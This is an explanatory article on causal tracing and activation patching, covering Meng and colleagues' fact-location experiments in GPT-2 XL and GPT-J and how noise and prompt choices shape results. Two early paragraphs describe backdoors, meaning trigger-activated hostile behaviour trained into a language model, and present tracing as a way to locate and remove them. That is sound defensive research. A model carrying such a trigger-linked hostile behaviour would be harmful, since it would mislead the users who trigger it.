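# Causal tracing: locating the parts of a neural network that carry a fact or a backdoor

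## What causal tracing is for and what it works on

Causal tracing is an experimental method for finding the internal parts of a neural network that carry an association from its input to its output. For example, a language model of the GPT family continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and causal tracing is a way to find which part of the model's computation connects the tower's name with the city's. The experimenter runs the model once on the intact sentence (the clean run) and once with noise obscuring the tower's name (the corrupted run). The experimenter then repeats the corrupted run but replaces a single internal value with its value from the clean run (the patched run). If "Seattle" returns, the part that held that value carries enough information about the tower to produce the answer.

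*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method under this name to find where GPT models recall facts. Researchers have since applied it to backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Locating a fact or a backdoor is useful because the location suggests which weights to change to correct the fact or remove the backdoor.

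### The grid of hidden states

The models are decoder-only transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. The model keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and updates it in a fixed sequence of layers. The hidden states form a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in Meng and colleagues' main experiment, has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt gives a grid of 480 states.

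A token's first state, before any layer has acted, is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. After that, each layer adds two contributions to what is already there. For token $i$ at layer $l$:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $h_i^{(l-1)}$ is the token's state after the previous layer. Each layer adds to this state rather than replacing it, so a contribution from layer 5 is still part of the sum at layer 40 unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

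The term $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of attention, the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. The layer computes it using only the previous layer's states for token $i$ and the tokens before it. Several attention heads run in parallel, each copying different information from different tokens.

The term $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the MLP module, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. In GPT-2 it takes the incoming state plus the attention output, normalises the sum, multiplies it by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix:

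$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the normalisation and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Some GPT variants compute attention and the MLP in parallel instead of in sequence, but the update is still a sum of the same three terms. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

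In the Space Needle example, the prediction comes from the column above "downtown", but the tower's name enters several columns earlier, so attention must move information between them at some layer. The states above "Needle" cannot depend on "is in downtown", the part that asks for the location, because those words come later. The architecture does not determine which layers are involved or whether the information that attention moves already includes the city, but a trace can investigate both.

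### Facts and backdoors as associations

Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in downtown, Seattle). The prompt states the subject and the relation. Separating the three parts lets the experimenter damage the subject's tokens, keep the wording of the relation the same in every run, and measure the probability that the model gives to the object.

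A backdoor is structured like a fact, with the trigger in place of the subject and the behaviour in place of the object. The trigger might be an odd word in a prompt, and the behaviour a hostile reply. For both facts and backdoors, training has linked an output to a pattern in the input, and the link must run through some set of hidden states, attention heads and MLP modules. The parallel is weaker for the relation, because a prompt has to ask for a fact about the Space Needle, whereas a trigger may work in almost any surrounding text. The behaviour can also be a whole manner of answering instead of one word, which makes it harder to measure and requires a different experimental design.

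### Why an intervention is necessary

An older way to look for information inside a network is to train a probe. Researchers collect hidden states for many inputs, label each input with a property, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the state. A high score on fresh inputs shows that the property can be decoded from the state, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the approach.

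*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and computes three internal values, $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle value reaches the output. A probe on the first value recovers $i+j$ perfectly, but changing that value has no effect on the output. For the input 1, 2, 3, the first value is 3. If we overwrite it with 9, the first value for the input 4, 5, 6, the output is still 6. If the network instead produced its output by adding the first and third values, the same swap would give 9 + 3 = 12. The probe would recover $i+j$ in both networks, so it can't distinguish them, but the swap can.

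Trained networks show the same gap in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probes with interventions in vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the states at the objects' positions, but those states had no causal influence on the answer. The middle-layer states at the same positions did influence the answer, although probes could decode the count from them only weakly, so a search by probe alone would have picked the wrong layer.

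A probe can mislead by picking up a correlate of the property, such as word frequency in place of part of speech, or, if the classifier is powerful enough, by fitting noise in states that hold no such information (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Researchers have tried to repair the method by removing what the probe finds. Belinkov describes work that repeatedly trained linear probes for a property, projected the property out of the hidden states, and then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. The conclusion was that probes do not always identify features the model uses.

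Probes are still useful. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed a true/false probe using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a hidden state as a few active features, and then removed selected features to see whether the model's behaviour flipped. Removing features chosen by taking into account how strongly they were active flipped it 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction. So a probe can help narrow the search, but the experimenters had to remove features to find out which ones mattered. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly treats probes as a way to generate hypotheses about which components matter, with further work, such as a causal intervention, needed to confirm them.

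Statisticians also distinguish between observing and intervening. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a lawn sprinkler, and both make the pavement slippery. Noticing that the sprinkler is running tells you something about the season, and hence about the rain. Turning it on yourself doesn't, so any change in the pavement is due to the sprinkler. Training a probe is like noticing the sprinkler, and overwriting a hidden state is like turning it on.

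### Mediation, from patients to language models

Researchers interpret the measured effect of intervening on one hidden state using causal mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect among the paths it takes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates this with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug's total effect is the difference in recovery between treatment and no treatment. Part of that effect is direct, and part goes through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

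Isolating the second route is awkward. Holding the aspirin constant blocks it and leaves the direct route, but there is nothing to hold constant that would block the direct route and leave the aspirin. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin that he or she would have taken under treatment. Write $Y$ for recovery, $Z$ for aspirin, $x$ for treatment and $x^*$ for no treatment, with $E$ for the average over patients. Then:

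$$\text{total effect} = E(Y_x) - E(Y_{x^*})$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = E(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}) - E(Y_{x^*})$$

With real patients this is rarely feasible. Nobody can know how much aspirin an untreated person would have taken under treatment without treating that person, who then no longer counts as untreated. (Pearl's paper also mentions a "back-door criterion", a condition on causal graphs that has nothing to do with planted backdoors.)

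The direct and indirect effects of a treatment can both be zero even when its total effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if given a drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. Suppose that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. The drug then cures the patient, but the indirect effect is zero because aspirin does nothing without the drug, and the direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. Direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total only in linear systems, and transformers are not linear. A component that works only in combination with another can therefore look irrelevant in a test that restores it alone.

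In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the framework to language models, which don't present the obstacle found with patients. The experimenter can run the same model on both versions of an input, record any internal value and insert it wherever they choose. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" and set only that neuron to the value it takes for "man".

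To study attention heads, they used longer sentences, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and changed "she" to "he". In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads together had the same effect as intervening on all 144, and the first six heads their selection procedure picked were all in layers 4 and 5. The effect was not concentrated this way in a randomly initialised copy of the model, so the pattern came from training. They also found that direct and indirect effects came close to adding up to the total, which they called surprising in a nonlinear model. They observed this for gender bias in the models they tested, and it may not hold for other behaviours.

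Meng and colleagues applied the framework to facts. They made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the subject's token vectors, then restored clean states one at a time and measured the probability of the correct object. Their traces pointed to MLP modules in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The parts of the experiment correspond to Pearl's as follows.

| | Pearl | Vig and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
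|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no drug | "The nurse said that" | prompt with noise on "Space Needle" |
| Changed condition | drug | "The man said that" | intact prompt |
| Mediator | aspirin | a neuron | a hidden state, or the output of an MLP or attention module |
| Outcome | recovery | ratio of "he" to "she" | probability of "Seattle" |

The total effect in the last column is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large indirect effect means information about the answer can pass through that state. It does not mean the model stores the fact there, because the state may only be passing on what earlier layers computed.

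### What the names refer to

Researchers use several names for these experiments, and use them inconsistently. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, treat activation patching, causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis as names for one technique. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also proposes "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but notes that other researchers use "activation patch" more broadly, to include ablation (removing a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average) or even arbitrary changes to an activation.

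Activation patching is the general technique of replacing an internal activation with its value from another run or with an average. Causal tracing is activation patching used to locate an association. In its original form, it restores clean states after noise has damaged the subject. The definitions of total and indirect effect come from mediation analysis.

An interchange intervention also replaces a value inside the network with one from a second input, but Geiger and colleagues designed it for a stricter test. They write down an algorithm that the network might implement, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", and match its steps to places in the network. They then check whether each swap changes the network's output exactly as the same swap would change the algorithm's. Causal tracing requires no such hypothesis, so it is easier to apply to a large model. It measures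 how much the output changes when one part changes, but does not identify what that part computes.

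## Tracing a fact through the model, step by step

Meng and colleagues released their causal tracing study in two versions, the first titled *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (2022). The steps below follow the later version where the two differ.

### The procedure

1. Collect factual prompts that the model completes correctly, and mark the tokens that name the subject.
2. Run the model on an intact prompt. Store the hidden state of every token after every layer, and record the probability of the correct object. This is the clean run.
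3. Run the model on the same prompt again, but add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer acts. Record the probability of the correct object. This is the corrupted run.
4. Repeat the corrupted run with the same noise. At one token and one layer, overwrite the hidden state with the state stored in step 2, then let the model compute everything that follows as usual. Record the probability again. This is the patched run.
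5. Repeat step 4 for every combination of token and layer.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with fresh noise until there are ten samples, and average the results.
7. Do the same for the other prompts, and average over prompts.

Step 1 is necessary because the method measures how much of a correct prediction it can recover. If a model has never learned where the Space Needle is, it has no correct prediction for the noise to disrupt. To find prompts, Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL complete sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 factual records they built for the study. The model generated the most probable token at each step. They kept each text that named the correct object before any other capitalised word, cut it off just before the object, and drew 1,000 of these texts at random.

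Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a looser filter when they traced facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They counted a fact as known if the correct object appeared anywhere in the first 36 tokens of the model's continuation, which left 652 facts. For a later experiment, they also required the object to have a probability of at least 2% as the next token, and only 489 facts passed. So for a quarter of the facts they traced, the clean run gave the correct object a probability below 2% at the position where they measured it.

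The noise in step 3 is Gaussian, with mean zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors, which Meng and colleagues estimated from a body of text. (The first version of the study gives a fixed value of 0.1 instead.) Arora (2023), in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, reproduced the trace of "The Space Needle is in downtown" on GPT-2 XL with published code, where three standard deviations come to about 0.135. One draw of noise on the four tokens of "The Space Needle" reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.976 in the clean run to 0.026. The ten most probable next tokens were then all cities or the beginnings of city names, such as "Los", "San" and "Toronto", and none had a probability above 0.033. The intact words "is in downtown" still led the model to predict a city, but the model no longer had the information to favour the right one. The next section compares other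 ways to damage the subject and score the answer.

The procedure averages over ten draws of noise because a single draw may by chance leave more or less of the name recognisable. Within each draw, the corrupted and patched runs should use the same noise, so that any difference between them comes from the restored state.

Overwriting a state in step 4 affects only later layers, at the same token and the tokens after it. Some results are therefore predictable and can be used to check the code. Restoring the final token's state after the last layer must bring back the full clean probability, because the model computes its prediction from that state alone. Restoring any token before the subject must do nothing, because the noise never reached it. Restoring a token after the subject must also do nothing if it is done before the first layer, because attention has not yet copied anything into that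 token.

For the seven-token Space Needle prompt in GPT-2 XL, step 5 requires 7 × 48 = 336 patched runs for each draw of noise. The experimenter can plot the results as a heatmap of tokens against layers, where a bright cell marks a state that restores much of the answer's probability.

### Calculating the effects

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct object $o$ in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run. For the patched run, write $P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o]$, where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the restored state of token $i$ at layer $l$. The total effect (TE) and the indirect effect (IE) of that state are:

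$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{IE}(i,l) = P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean over $N$ prompts, after averaging over the noise draws for each prompt:

$$\text{AIE}(i,l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\text{IE}_k(i,l)$$

Prompts differ in length, so the fifth token of one prompt has no natural counterpart in another. Meng and colleagues therefore grouped tokens by role, such as the last token of the subject or the last token of the prompt, and averaged the results within each group.

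Hase and colleagues traced the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922. Suppose that restoring some part of the model raised the probability to 0.600, a value invented for this example. The indirect effect of that part would be 0.600 − 0.001 = 0.599.

Hase and colleagues also divide the indirect effect by the total effect. In the example, 0.599/0.922 is about 0.65, so the restoration recovered 65% of what the noise removed. The fraction makes prompts easier to compare, since a gain of 0.10 is nearly a complete recovery when the clean probability is 0.12 but a minor one when it is 0.92. It is unstable when the total effect is close to zero, as with facts whose clean probability was below 2%, because a trivial change can then produce a large fraction.

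An indirect effect can also be negative, if restoring the clean state makes the right answer less likely. The effects of different states do not add up to the total effect, because they can overlap. For example, the states of one token at layers 14, 15 and 16 share most of their content, because each layer adds to the previous state. If restoring any one of them recovers 60% of the probability, the three effects sum to 180%, because each restoration recovers much the same 60%.

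### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

On the 1,000 prompts, Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave the correct object an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run. The average can be this low for facts the model knows because the filter required only that the object's first token be the most probable next token. The 97.6% for "Seattle" is far above this average. Noise lowered the average to 8.47%, so the average total effect was 18.6 points (18.5 using the rounded averages).

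Restoring single hidden states had strong effects in two regions of the grid. One of them, the late site, is at the final token of the prompt, in the last layers. Meng and colleagues considered this unsurprising, since everything the model uses for its prediction has to reach that token eventually.

The early site is at the last subject token, and the study presents it as the new discovery. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, or 47% of the total effect. (The study numbers layers from 0, so layer 15 is the sixteenth.) A state at this site that brings back "Seattle" must carry information about the tower that the model computed before it processed the words "is in downtown", which come later in the prompt.

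The paper's figures for this peak do not agree. A gain of 8.7 points over 8.47% would bring the average probability to about 17.2%, but in the appendix, restoring the state at this layer and token raises it to only 15.0%, a gain of 6.5 points. The peak is at the same place in both accounts, but its height is uncertain by about two points. The appendix gives the same 15.0% for a separate experiment on MLP modules, where it fits the 6.6-point gain reported in the main text, so Meng and colleagues may have repeated that figure by mistake. The appendices of the study's two versions also contain identical averages, although their descriptions of the noise differ.

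Two checks support the early site. The 95% confidence intervals separate the peaks from the surrounding layers. The last subject token is the last one to receive noise, so its prominence might have been a side effect of where the noise stops. Meng and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the token after the subject as well. The effects shrank somewhat but remained concentrated at the last subject token.

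The two sites also appeared when the experimenters added no noise. In one trace, they ran a prompt about the sport Shaquille O'Neal played (basketball) and copied in one state at a time from the corresponding prompt about Megan Rapinoe (soccer). A single copied state was enough to change the prediction from basketball to soccer, and the strongest effects were again at an early and a late site. In the first version of the study, the experimenters interpreted the early site as "knowing" the fact and the late site as "saying" the word.

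They also compared the traces with integrated gradients, a method that estimates each state's contribution by adding up the output's sensitivity to small changes in that state. Those heatmaps were scattered and did not single out the last subject token. The comparison shows that not every measure of importance would reveal the early site, but it doesn't show which method is right.

### Facts that do not fit the average

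The best layer varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues chose the most effective layer at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the restored probability averaged 19.5%, higher than the average for any single fixed layer. Some of that gain comes from the selection, since the maximum of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. But Hase and colleagues found a wide spread when they traced 652 facts in GPT-J, using MLP outputs instead of whole hidden states. Many facts peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well away from the layers that the average trace suggests.

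The decisive token also varies between prompts. For a prompt about who developed NTFS, a file system, the last letter of the name was decisive in recalling "Microsoft", consistent with the average trace. For a very similar prompt about Windows Media Player, the decisive token was the first word, "Windows". Recalling the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters depended on "Mitsubishi", and restoring the state at "Electric" had a slightly harmful effect or none. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the title "Madame" mattered most, which suggests that the model predicted a French city because the title is French.

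A plausible explanation for these cases is that the information appears at the first token where the model has enough of the name to identify the subject. This is usually the last token, as with "Needle", which completes a name that "Space" leaves open. But "Windows" and "Mitsubishi" already identify the company before the name ends.

In another example, the model correctly predicted that a musician plays the piano, but no group of MLP outputs within the musician's name was decisive. The prediction seemed to depend on the word "performing" elsewhere in the prompt. The filter checks only whether the answer is correct, so it kept this prompt even though the model may have been guessing from the context instead of recalling anything about the person.

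### Separating the MLP modules from attention

A hidden state combines the outputs of many modules, so we cannot tell from its effect which kind of module produced the useful information. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of individual MLP and attention modules, but the effects were generally negligible.

The way a transformer builds its hidden states explains why. If we write out the update for every layer up to $l$, numbering the first layer 1, a token's state is:

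$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{j=1}^{l} a_i^{(j)} + \sum_{j=1}^{l} m_i^{(j)}$$

The state after sixteen layers is the sum of 33 terms: the token's initial vector, sixteen attention outputs and sixteen MLP outputs. Restoring the state replaces all 33 terms with their clean values, while restoring one MLP output replaces only that term and leaves the effects of the noise in the others. Meng and colleagues concluded that the decisive information accumulates over many layers.

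They therefore restored ten adjacent layers together. For a window labelled $l$, they took the clean MLP outputs from layers $l-4$ to $l+5$ at one token and inserted them into the corrupted run. The window labelled 17, for example, covers layers 13 to 22. They did the same for attention. Windows near the first or last layer contain fewer layers.

At the last subject token, the average indirect effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP windows and 1.6 for attention. At the final prompt token, attention was more important. The table gives the peaks, and the effect in its last row is calculated from the reported probability.

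| What they restored | Token | Layer or window label | Average probability after restoring | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | last subject token | 15 | 15.0% as reported; 17.2% implied by the effect | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP outputs | last subject token | 17 | 15.0% | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | last subject token | – | about 10.1%, implied by the effect | 1.6 points |
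| Ten attention outputs | final token | 32 | 16.5% | about 8.0 points |

The late attention peak is consistent with attention carrying information from the subject to the end of the prompt at around layers 28 to 37. The early MLP peak comes well before those layers. For individual prompts, restoring the right window of MLP outputs typically recovered most of the prediction. Choosing the best window for each prompt gave an average of 23.6% for MLP outputs and 19.4% for attention, compared with 27.0% in the clean run, although selecting the best window again raises these averages.

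Windows make the effect large enough to measure, but they blur its location. A strong effect at label 17 means that the ten outputs together are enough to raise the probability. All ten may contribute a little, or three may account for most of the increase. A ten-layer window also covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL but more than a third of GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

Hase and colleagues measured how window size affects a trace. In GPT-J, larger windows produced larger effects, so effect sizes from different window sizes are not comparable. They also found an artefact at the first and last layers, where the window is cut short. With a ten-layer window and layers numbered from 1, the result for layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, and the result for layer 5 from restoring layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 therefore tends to show a larger effect because its window is longer. With smaller windows,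 the peaks that had clustered at layer 5 moved towards layer 1, and those at layer 24 moved towards layer 28. They used a five-layer window by default.

### Freezing the later MLP modules

The windowed traces show that clean MLP outputs can bring back the answer. Meng and colleagues used a further experiment to test whether the hidden states at the early site depend on MLP modules for their effect. It adds one intervention to the procedure:

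1. In the corrupted run, record the output of every MLP module at the last subject token.
2. Restore one clean hidden state at that token, as in an ordinary trace.
3. In all later layers, hold the MLP outputs at that token at the values recorded in step 1, so that they cannot respond to the restored state.
4. Compare the resulting indirect effect with the ordinary one.

Suppose we restore the state at layer 5. In an ordinary trace, the MLP module at layer 6 receives a nearly clean input and adds a nearly clean output. With the modules frozen, it adds the same output as in the corrupted run, whatever its input. Attention and the MLP modules at other tokens can still use the restored state. If the effect disappears, the state at layer 5 must have worked mainly through the MLP modules above it.

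In GPT-2 XL, states in the lowest layers lost their effect when the later MLP modules could not respond to them, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Meng and colleagues inferred that the modules in between perform the decisive computation on the lower states, and that the higher states already contain its output.

Part of this pattern is built into the experiment, because a state in a higher layer has fewer MLP modules after it to freeze. At the last layer there are none, so the frozen and ordinary effects must be equal. How early the two become similar is more informative. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, ran the test on GPT-J and found that the gap shrank after layer 8. About twenty MLP modules still followed at that token, but freezing them made much less difference. This is hard to explain if all MLP modules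 contribute equally.

Freezing also mixes a clean hidden state with MLP outputs from a corrupted run. No ordinary prompt would produce this combination, so the mismatch might account for some of the lost effect. The size of the gap is therefore less reliable than the layer at which it closes.

### The hypothesis about where the model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues proposed the localized knowledge hypothesis, which places factual recall in MLP modules in a range of middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Each module takes an input that identifies the subject and adds information about the subject's properties to the hidden state. These additions accumulate, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the final token.

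For the Space Needle, attention in the early layers would first gather "The", "Space" and "Need" into the state above "le", the last piece of "Needle". Meng and colleagues described this step in the mass-editing study. MLP modules in the middle layers would then respond to the assembled name by adding vectors that represent facts about the tower, including its city. Attention in the higher layers would carry this information to "downtown", where the model would use it to predict "Seattle".

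Under the hypothesis, an MLP module is a memory that stores values under keys. The module's first matrix and nonlinear function turn the incoming state into a pattern of active neurons, which is the key. Its second matrix turns the key into the value, a vector that the module adds to the state. Earlier research had described MLP layers in this way, and other work had found attention heads that copy information between tokens. Causal tracing added evidence about which layers and which token are involved.

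The single-state traces support the hypothesis's choice of token, apart from exceptions such as Windows Media Player. The windowed and frozen traces support its claim that MLP modules in a limited range of layers play a role, but they don't show what the modules add. The modules might add "Seattle", or they might add only the information that "Space" and "Needle" together name a particular tower, with a later step retrieving the city. Restoring their outputs would bring back the right answer in either case, and freezing them would remove it.

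Meng and colleagues also proposed that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. They based this partly on a study of the transformer BERT, which they cite as evidence that layers can be swapped with little change in behaviour. Hase and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both readings can be right if only large swaps are harmful, but then the layers are interchangeable only within limits. To test whether a single middle layer could hold a fact, Meng and colleagues then changed the weights of one MLP module. A later section covers this experiment.

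### The same traces in other models

Meng and colleagues repeated the traces on two models smaller than GPT-2 XL (GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large) and two larger ones (GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters in 44 layers). For the larger models, they rescaled the noise to match the size of the token vectors and reused the GPT-2 XL prompts, except those for which the larger models would have predicted a different object.

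In every model, MLP windows had strong effects at the last subject token, although the peak layer varied. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention again dominated at the final token. This agreement across a sixtyfold range of sizes makes it unlikely that the early site is peculiar to GPT-2 XL. However, the prompts were largely the same throughout, so the comparison is more informative about differences between models than about other kinds of facts.

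In the larger models, attention in the first layers at the last subject token had a more visible effect than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggested that a model with fewer layers has to gather the subject's name within one or two of them, which would concentrate the effect. They also said that attention may play a larger part in storing facts in these models. The first explanation is consistent with the hypothesis, but the second would mean that MLP modules are not the only place where the model stores facts. In GPT-NeoX, restoring part of the name at subject tokens before the last one made the correct answer less likely.

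The depth of the "middle layers" also varies between models. In GPT-2 XL, the most effective MLP window was centred about 35% of the way through the model. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues used the freezing test to select layers 3 to 8 as the critical range, roughly 10% to 30% of the way through. A researcher who wants to locate facts in a new model therefore has to run a new trace rather than convert the layer numbers from an old one.

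## Choosing how to damage the input and what to measure

Meng and colleagues damaged the subject with random noise, measured the probability of the right answer, restored MLP outputs ten layers at a time, and copied clean states into a corrupted run rather than the reverse. Another experimenter might have made any of these four choices differently. Each affects how high a peak is, and some determine whether there is a peak at all.

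### Noise or a replacement subject

Adding noise requires only the original prompt. The main alternative is to replace the subject with a similar one. For example, the clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". The corrupted prompt is still an ordinary sentence, with its own correct answer, "Rome". The two subjects must have the same number of tokens so that every state in one run has a counterpart in the other.

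Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods, noise and replacement, on 145 pairs of factual prompts from Meng and colleagues' data. One pair matched the Eiffel Tower with the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. Each prompt in a pair served once as the clean prompt. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0%. They restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost vanished with replacement, whichever output measure they used. Across several window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the replacement peak.

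Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model outside its normal operation, because the model never received such vectors in training. Their evidence comes from a task whose mechanism researchers know in more detail. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified attention heads in GPT-2 small that perform this task. At the end of the sentence, some of these heads, called name mover heads, attend to an earlier name and copy it into the prediction.

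On clean prompts, the name movers' attention to "Mary" averaged 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the right answer became "John", and the heads attended to "John" much as they had attended to "Mary" before. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split the heads' attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

The divided attention is weak evidence on its own, since attention would also be divided if the model simply lacked information about which name appears twice. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. It restored the clean activations of another group of heads, which largely controls where the name movers attend. This brought back the whole effect under replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half under noise (0.49), so noise must have disturbed something else that the name movers depend on. Noise also made a head in the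 first layer appear to harm the task, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps.

The methods also gave different results on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 45. When the measure was probability, noise picked out seven helpful heads and replacement picked out three, with two in common. With the logit difference, each method picked out five helpful heads, with three in common. Zhang and Nanda describe the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint, which is fair for the probability results but less so for the logit difference.

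Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results from noise are illusory or inflated, and their arithmetic experiments suggest that noise does not always exaggerate peaks. They gave GPT-J two solved problems and a third to complete, corrupted the numbers in the third, and restored one MLP module at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, the contrast reversed, and replacement gave the sharper peak by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

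The two methods also differ in what a restored state must do to raise the probability of "Paris". Noise removes most of what the name conveys, so a restored state can raise the probability just by indicating a European landmark. The Colosseum prompt already indicates one, so a restored state has to supply what distinguishes Paris from Rome and outweigh the evidence for Rome in all the other states. Some of the difference in peak height may come from this harder test, but the experiment on the 145 pairs does not separate the two explanations.

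Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever a suitable partner exists, and noise otherwise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also prefer pairs of real prompts, and wrote that noise had not seen much recent use. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models judge sources, still used noise. It added the noise to whole passages presenting an analyst's claim, using three standard deviations and ten draws as in the original method.

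### How much noise

The noise must be strong enough to hide the name. When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise's standard deviation from three times that of the token vectors to equal to it, the total effects became very small. If noise lowers the probability of the answer only from 0.27 to 0.25, for example, full recovery raises it by just 0.02, and the experimenter can hardly tell one state's effect from another's.

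The shape of the noise mattered less. Meng and colleagues tried a uniform distribution with a range of three standard deviations either way, and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real token vectors. Both gave smaller effects than the original noise, but still large enough for a trace. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with a noise level only slightly below the original, the model can still complete the prompt correctly. Stronger noise hides the name more reliably but moves the vectors further from those used in training.

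Token vectors differ in scale between models, so the same amount of noise damages the input more in some models than in others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. It kept the three-standard-deviation rule but estimated the standard deviation separately for each model.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) tested how sensitive a result was to the noise level. In sparse MoE models, a layer has several alternative MLP modules, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. After an initial trace had selected one expert in layer 44 of a Qwen3 model, the experimenters varied the noise and measured whether that expert's effect remained positive. This test can show that the effect depends on a particular noise level,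 but finding out whether a different level would have led to another expert being selected would require repeating the whole trace.

### A trace reveals only what differs between the inputs

A patch can change the output only if the activation it inserts differs from the one it overwrites. Patching therefore cannot detect any part of the model that behaves identically in both runs, however much the model relies on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can locate parts that distinguish the two people, but not parts that recognise political leaders in general or make the model answer with a country.

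The corrupted prompt therefore determines what the experiment traces. Heimersheim and Nanda describe several options for the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Changing it to "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark. Translating it into Italian traces the language of the prompt, while the model may use the same components to recall the fact in both runs. To trace which property of the landmark the model retrieves, the experimenter can compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of". Meng and colleagues add noise only to the subject, so their traces are much more informative about how the model processes "Space Needle" than about how it processes "is in downtown".

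*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used this property to study how models count letters. The clean prompt was "The number of a's in apple is", with the answer 1. One corrupted prompt changed the word to "ada" (answer 2), another changed the letter to "p" (also 2), and a third changed both (0). Running all three distinguishes states that carry the word from states that carry the letter.

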